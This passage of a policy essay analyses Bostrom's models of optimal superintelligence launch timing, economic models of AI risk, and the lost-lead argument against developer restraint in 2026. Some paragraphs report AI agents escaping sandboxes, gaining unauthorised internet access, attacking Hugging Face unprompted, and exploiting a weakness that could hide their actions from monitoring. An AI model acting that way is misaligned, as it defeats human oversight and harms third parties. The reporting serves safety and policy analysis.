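Bostrom then changes the value people place on future years. The table gives his results for a starting risk of 50%. Here a rate of 50% means that the risk halves every year, which is slightly faster than in the hand calculation. The last two columns include the changes from the columns before them.

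| Safety progress per year | Every year counts equally | 3% discount rate | Life after launch also twice as good | Extra years also worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
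| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the optimal wait because it reduces the gain from a successful launch. At a 3% annual rate, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes a person's future less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable. If life after the launch is much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner.

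None of these changes moves the best wait by more than a few years when progress is at least 10% a year, but they can move it from zero to over a century when progress is slow. Bostrom's finding that waits are usually short is therefore reliable only if safety research makes steady progress.

In the last column, the planner is less willing to gamble. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom represents this by valuing a life of *x* discounted years in proportion to *x* raised to the power 0.74, a typical exponent in health economics. Someone with this preference would refuse the coin flip but accept it if winning multiplied their remaining life by 2.6. Accepting even those odds seems bold, and people whose answers about ordinary lifespans fit the formula might still reject a gamble with everyone's life at stake.

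A launch after a short wait can also be dangerous. Under the assumptions in the last column, if progress is 1% a year, the planner launches when the risk is 48%, having removed almost none of the original risk. The risk at launch is still 21% at 10% a year, and it falls to 4% only at 50% a year.

### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom's multiphase model reflects his view that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the actual system, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. The risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, at 25% for the next year, at 5% or 10% for five more years, and at 2% after that. It falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

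The table shows the best pause, measured from when the system first exists, for the versions with ordinary progress of 5% a year. The starting risk is the risk a launch today would carry if it were possible.

| When the system exists | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
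| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years keep appearing because the model assumes that progress slows at those times. The model is a good argument for pausing while research on the finished system is going quickly, but it provides no independent evidence about how long the fast progress will last.

Bostrom also lets the planner choose how soon the system is built. If it would normally take five years to build and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, five years earlier than before. He bases his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" on this result. But because the planner skips five years of research, the risk at launch is about 26% instead of 20%. The plan also assumes that researchers would learn just as much from the finished system without those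 five years of preparation. If they would learn less, building it sooner would reduce the benefit of the pause.

The best pause also depends on the death rate during it. If the system exists now and the starting risk is 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. It falls to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles, perhaps because near-superintelligent systems make war or terrorism more deadly. If other medical advances against aging cut the death rate to the level that superintelligence would achieve, the best pause rises to 18 years, or to 34 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom thinks such advances are more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

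### Testing replaces a date with a policy

None of the calculations so far includes expected learning, because the planner knows from the start how large the risk is and how quickly research will lower it. Waiting makes the system safer but gives the planner no new information.

Bostrom adds learning by making the planner unsure of the risk. When the system first exists, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they lower the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

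The planner no longer chooses a date in advance. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and continue research if it fails. In the version where the system will exist in five years and ordinary progress is 5%, the average pause is 1.1 years if the true risk was 1% when the system first existed, and 5.5 years if it was 99%.

To isolate the effect of learning, Bostrom compares this planner with one who is equally unsure but will get no test results.

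| When the system exists | Ordinary safety progress | Average pause, no tests | Average pause, tests | Average risk at launch, no tests | Average risk at launch, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Now | 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| In 5 years | 5% a year | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| In 10 years | 10% a year | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |

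Testing lengthens the average pause in four of his eight versions and shortens it in the other four. In the second row, a planner without tests waits 6.3 years in case the system is dangerous, while a planner with tests can launch much sooner if the system passes. In the third row, a planner without tests doesn't find a long pause worthwhile on average, but tests identify the cases where it is. As in Epstein's theorem, the fact that information is valuable doesn't determine whether the prospect of getting it should lead the planner to act sooner or later.

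Testing makes the planner better off in every version, but by less than 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. He notes that real tests could also direct research toward the most serious problems. As with climate research, the gains depend on decision-makers responding to the results.

### Income against extinction

Bostrom's models count years of life and leave out money. As Bostrom summarizes it, the economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) examines how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

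In a simple version of the model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Growth and risk both stop when society switches the AI off. At the start, people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk until that ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

| How the value of consumption changes | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
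|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk aversion of 1 | 40 | 55 times the start | 33% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times the start | 4% |
| Relative risk aversion of 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times the start | 2% |

If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit, so people keep risking extinction for higher income until they are very rich. At higher values, they soon gain little from more money and would lose a great deal by dying. Estimates of the coefficient span this whole range, so the prospect of higher income could justify either a large risk of extinction or almost none.

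Jones found that society should accept a much larger total risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income does, and someone who values every year equally would accept up to a 50% risk of dying now to double their remaining life. Medical advances are therefore a much stronger reason to take a large risk than economic growth is.

Jones's model has no expected learning, because society already knows the risk and the growth rate. Society can also switch the AI off at any time, so deployment is reversible until the AI kills everyone. The model is better suited to deciding how long to keep using a risky but controllable technology than to deciding whether to launch a system that society could never switch off.

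According to Bostrom, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that faster economic growth may improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raises near-term danger, because richer societies spend more on safety. Growth would then shorten the period in which a society can build dangerous technology but is unwilling to pay for protection. Faster growth helps only if safety spending can lower the risk in time.

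### Learning from research or from use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly the sectors of an economy should adopt a new technology when society learns over time whether it is dangerous. They find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should sometimes be slower for a technology that promises faster growth.

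Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the best rate of AI adoption depends on how society learns about AI's harms. If people discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption reveals them sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can later stop using AI.

An example with ten sectors and two periods shows both effects. A technology has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case each sector that uses it gains 1 per period. Otherwise, each of those sectors loses 3 per period. Any news arrives after the first period. "Permanent" means that a sector can't stop using the technology once it has started.

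| What society can learn, and whether adoption is permanent | Adopt nowhere at first | Adopt in one sector at first | Adopt everywhere at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| The truth, from research; permanent | 8 | 7.6 | 4 |
| The truth, only from use; permanent | 2 | 7.6 | 4 |
| The truth, from research; reversible | 8 | 8.2 | 10 |
| The truth, only from use; reversible | 2 | 8.2 | 10 |

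If society will learn nothing more about the technology, it should adopt it everywhere, because each use has a positive expected value. If research will reveal the technology's true value and adoption is permanent, society should wait, as in the original irreversibility effect. If society can learn that value only by using the technology, it should try it in one sector. If adoption is reversible, society can start everywhere and stop after bad news.

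Learning from use can also make society adopt a technology it would otherwise reject. Suppose the harm is 6 per sector instead of 3. Each use then has a negative expected value, so a society that will learn nothing never adopts it. If society can learn from use, a trial in one sector is worth 6.4 even if that sector can never stop using the technology, because there is an 80% chance that the other nine will benefit.

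These results assume that a trial in one sector puts only that sector at risk. Suppose instead that a harmful system causes a single loss of 100, however many sectors use it. If society can learn only from use, a trial in one sector is worth −11.2 and adopting everywhere at once is worth −4, so society should never start. Gans's argument therefore works well for harms that appear gradually and stay local, such as errors in a company's customer service. It gives little support for launching a system that might escape human control, because the first trial could do enough harm to prevent any more.

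### What critics object to

Bostrom also posted his paper on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. Jan Kulveit objected there that the models ignore much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Kulveit added that in Bostrom's comparison with surgery, a planner decides when to operate without asking the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient would still make the final decision and that the analysis is meant to inform it. He also thought AI could help people understand the world, for instance by explaining it better.

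Häggström shares this objection. A defender could answer that people are confused about what they want and would prefer an early launch if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He rejects paternalism that gives people a chance of a very long life at a 95% risk of killing everyone, though he doesn't reject all paternalism.

Another reader on LessWrong argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on small chances of immortality. The arithmetic supports this, since a 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 that people would otherwise have. A generation that cared only about itself and had no safer option would take the gamble, even though nobody would be born afterward if it failed.

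Bostrom answered that he regards this view as only one part of a more complicated ethical position, and that it's useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that it is closer to how governments behave than a view that gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, since governments spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future. The reader agreed that people care less about future generations but pointed out that caring less is very different from not caring at all.

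In the hand calculation, even modest concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. With progress of 10% a year, existing people have the best chance of living through a successful launch, 64%, if they wait 9 years, until the risk of extinction is 20%. Waiting 15 years lowers their chance only to 61% but cuts the risk to 11%. If they would give up a tenth of the 64% chance for the sake of later generations, they should wait about 19 years, until the risk is 7%.

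Critics also worry about how people will use the paper. Häggström argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the analysis of future generations for later, even though Bostrom says the paper doesn't support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for going faster, without the assumptions behind it. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

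## Ceding development to less cautious actors

In the models of when to launch superintelligence, a single planner can wait as long as is optimal. In practice, several companies in the United States and China are developing advanced AI, and a company that holds back can't make the others do the same. A common argument against restraint is that if a careful developer slows down, a less careful one will take the lead and launch a more dangerous system before the careful one can catch up. Restraint would then also cause a permanent loss.

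### When restraint raises the risk

Suppose the leading developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it launches a superintelligence at its present pace. More safety work would lower the risk to 6%, but there is a probability *q* that the extra time would cost the developer its lead. A rival would then launch with a risk of 20%. If the leader restrains itself, the total risk is

6% × (1 − *q*) + 20% × *q* = 6% + 14% × *q*.

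This is less than 10% only if *q* is below 4/14, or about 29%. Restraint subtracts 4 percentage points if the leader stays ahead and adds 10 if it doesn't. The table shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Restraint lowers total risk if the chance of losing the lead is |
|---|---|
| None | Below 29% |
| The leader has an even chance of regaining the lead before anyone launches | Below 57% |
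| The leader has a 75% chance of regaining the lead | Anything |
| The rival's risk is 10% | Anything below 100% |
| The rival's risk is 15% | Below 44% |
| The rival's risk is 50% | Below 9% |
| Safety work lowers the leader's risk only to 9% | Below 9% |

The leader might also lose its lead even if it doesn't slow down. If there is a 20% chance of that, the risk without restraint is 12%, and restraint is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the lead with restraint is below 43%. The objection that a rival might overtake a cautious company therefore depends on how much caution raises that chance.

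The safety work in this example could be research that finds the fault in four out of ten dangerous systems before launch. Only a developer that still leads can use the results. That developer is in the same position as the official who studies invasive carp while the fish may already be entering the lake.

### Why going first may not help

The calculation assumes that only the first launch matters. But if the leader launches safely and the rival launches a year later, the rival's 20% risk remains. The total risk from both launches is 28% if the leader hurries and about 25% if it takes time for more safety work, whichever company goes first. Keeping the lead therefore lowers the risk only if the leader's system protects people from the rival's system or the leader can stop the rival from launching.

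In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) mentions the more drastic possibility of favoring a development path that gives one actor a decisive advantage over everyone else. That actor could then stop others from launching dangerous systems. Being first would be extremely important, but everyone else would have to trust the leader with enormous power.

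Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever would be a permanent loss even if nobody died, and this loss could be included in the rival's 20%. But this concern applies only to some rivals. It wouldn't apply if Anthropic lost its lead to another American company.

### How long a lead lasts

Leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI, a research organization, counted 17 changes at the top of its capabilities index from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

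A company can also give up part of its lead and remain near the front. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Yet in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, published that September, Alberto still named Anthropic and OpenAI as the two companies that dominate the frontier, and thought others would struggle to catch up. This is only one case, and Anthropic could presumably keep using the model in its own research during the delay.

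Past changes of leader may be a poor guide to future ones if AI takes over more of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers thought help from AI explained much of the speedup. If the leader's models speed up its research and the follower's weaker models don't, the leader might pull away permanently.

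Faster research widens the leader's advantage in capability but doesn't by itself lengthen its lead in time. If a follower reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, it also gets each improvement in AI research assistance six months later, so it stays six months behind. At twice the speed, though, those six months cover as much progress as a year did before. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader can use the wider capability gap to keep the follower from catching up, for example by buying most of the available chips or keeping its best models to itself.

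### How much of a lead a pause uses up

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the initial training stage, for its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only 12% to 23% of a six- to twelve-month lead over Chinese developers. A short pause is therefore most likely to give the lead to a domestic rival. If that rival is about as careful as the leader, the change hardly affects total risk.

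Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The delay could grow over time, and safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

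Such a wait delays research less than a full stop would because researchers can keep using older models. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. In 90 days at the old speed, the company does work that would take 60 days with the new model, so the wait sets it back 30 days. A 14-day wait sets it back about five days. With three such models a year, a 90-day rule would set American developers back about three months annually. If Chinese developers kept their present pace and had no such rule, a lead of six to twelve months would last two to four years.

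### Whether rivals slow down too

That estimate assumes Chinese developers don't depend on American progress, but they may. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorized distillation (training one model on a stronger one's outputs). These measures would make little sense if followers gained nothing from the leader's work.

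Suppose a follower is nine months behind and the leader stops for a year. A follower that does its own research ends up three months ahead. One that can only copy catches up after nine months and then has nothing left to copy. The pause doesn't slow it before then, because it can still learn from models the leader has already released. A follower's dependence on the leader therefore does more to keep the leader from being overtaken than to keep its lead from shrinking.

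If the leader trains a new model but doesn't release it, followers can't learn from the model's outputs and the leader keeps its research advantage. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about systems that escape control inside the company, as one of OpenAI's research models partly did in September.

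A leader's restraint may also make its rivals more careful. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that when new employees chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. If imitation lowered the rival's risk from 20% to 15%, the leader could accept a 44% chance of losing the lead instead of 29%.

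However, Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn explain that this is dangerous because developers in a race may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests, and avoid control methods that make a system slower or more expensive to run. A leader that hurries to stay ahead of a reckless rival could thus make that rival more reckless.

### What developers did in 2026

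Anthropic moved toward the lost-lead argument in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. The revision made pausing depend on the company's lead, so Anthropic no longer promised to stop if a competitor was close behind. Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their work that year.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
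|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Part of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results | Two weeks, announced in August |
| Anthropic | Some riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced in August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days in September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
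| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could learn little from the models of the time about the dangers of later ones. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

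In terms of the calculation, he was arguing that extra time now reduces the leader's own risk more than before, though this depends on how companies use the time. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 Anthropic employees were moving to safety work. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought such moves made the announcement more than a delay, because they also reduced the company's capabilities research.

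OpenAI's September pause in training shows what a developer can learn in a short time. OpenAI paused after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, which is about an eighth of a three-month lead.

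The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found further weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

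### Whether rivals gained

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic held back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google said the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents.

This is weak evidence that Anthropic lost its lead because of its restraint. Google must have started work on those models before Anthropic announced its delay, and Anthropic also released new versions of two models on November 9, according to Tech Trenches. The delay affects a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to train, so any loss would appear only in 2027. Investors didn't seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day.

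In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". No developer has yet tested the argument that pausing means losing the lead, because none has paused long enough to use up a typical lead over its rivals.

### An argument that every developer can make

A developer that considers itself careful can always say that its rivals are worse. Suppose two companies are equally careful, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it hurries and a 6% chance if it takes its time. But each believes the other's risk is twice as high, at 20% if it hurries and 12% if it doesn't. Only the first launch matters. If both companies move at the same pace, each is equally likely to launch first. If only one hurries, it has an 80% chance of launching first.

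| What the companies do | Total risk as company A sees it | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hurry | 15% | 10% |
| A takes its time, B hurries | 17.2% | 9.2% |
| A hurries, B takes its time | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| Both take their time | 9% | 6% |

If company A expects company B to hurry, A hurries too, because it thinks slowing down would raise the risk from 15% to 17.2%. B reasons the same way, so both hurry, and the true risk is 10%. Either company would have lowered the true risk by slowing down alone.

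Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn set aside policy advice that would benefit nobody if everyone followed it. For example, if two actors each had a stronger reason than usual to harm the other, the general advice would be to attack each other more, which neither would want. The advice to keep developing because others are less careful fails in the same way when every developer follows it.

A would still be right to worry about losing its lead if B's risk really were 20%. But every developer has reason to think well of itself, so A's opinion is poor evidence that B is more dangerous. Outsiders need an independent comparison of how the companies work.

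In the table, Company A prefers to take its time if B does the same, because the risk then falls from 10.4% to 9%. With these numbers, A should take its time if it is at least 61% sure that B will. The lost-lead argument therefore counts against restraint by one developer alone, not against restraint by all of them.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop it first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favor a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, his case must rest on his other two reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely.

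### Checking that others are holding back

Outsiders can't easily confirm even an announced pause. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The 14-day rule also covers only capabilities work, and Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities work rather than safety work. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

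Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi says companies have not given them the full access promised, in part to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who can't see every training run could easily miss an important one.

Developers also need to agree on what to limit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and proposed common limits that no developer would cross until monitoring had reached an agreed milestone, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Altman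 supported the idea.

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, the unit of text it processes. A lower value means better prediction. He expects new transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that this figure isn't comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do.

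Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and each has a total error of 100. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their errors per token are 0.77 and 0.63. A limit of 0.7 would stop the second model but not the first. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, though the companies would still have to test their models on the same text and show that no model had been trained on it.

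A limit on compute, the amount of calculation used in training, would avoid the problem with tokens, and inspectors can count chips. But regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, because it would weaken as methods improved. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow results that originally took eight times as much compute.

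Some kinds of coordination between companies also face legal obstacles, and Amodei thinks they will need government support. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman explained three proposals to OpenAI's employees in October and emphasizes how hard it will be to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Restraint between the United States and China

An American law could bind American companies but would leave Chinese ones free to continue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither mentions a limit on development.

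According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November talks in Shenzhen that the aims were to avoid misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. They did not put this agreement in writing, and Trump said the United States opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology.

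The talks could still make restraint safer. A government that hears quickly about an accident abroad is less likely to mistake it for an attack, and shared testing methods could lower the risk from whichever country leads. But the talks give neither country a way to check that the other is holding back.

For now, Amodei relies on keeping China behind. He supports three chip bills, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Chip restrictions could lengthen the American lead and so leave more room for caution, but they may also make joint restraint harder to achieve. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

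### How a pause can backfire

According to Alberto, Trump's response to the September essay was that "whoever wins AI wins". This reaction resembles one of the ways Bostrom lists in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Calling for a pause draws attention to how much power AI could bring, which may make governments compete harder.

An agreement to pause brings its own dangers. Some countries may cheat by moving their research into secret programs, or one may accuse another of cheating and start a conflict. If the agreement exempts national security, developers may move from civilian to military work, where there is more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. In that case, a pause could make the same researchers less careful, as well as handing the lead to someone less careful.

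Badly designed rules could also slow useful products without reducing the serious risks, because companies would spend their time on paperwork instead of safety. Freedom Bunker quotes a related objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argues that Amodei says nothing about how to keep regulators trustworthy, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition.

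Other items on Bostrom's list concern public opinion. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, later warnings may lose credibility. A pause that caused a recession could make people more willing to fight over limited resources. The campaign for a pause could radicalize some supporters, while AI companies might unite to play down the risk and push safety researchers aside.

The length of a pause matters too. If available hardware and the efficiency of algorithms each doubled every year, developers could use the equivalent of 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause as before it. They would also have missed three years of experience with weaker systems. In the most extreme case Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, at which point no government could control them.

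Bostrom lists what can go wrong without saying how likely it is, and many items apply mainly to long or poorly enforced pauses. OpenAI's 11 days, for example, gave rivals no time to build up unused computing power. He also notes that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, since governments and companies might fund more safety research as a more acceptable alternative.
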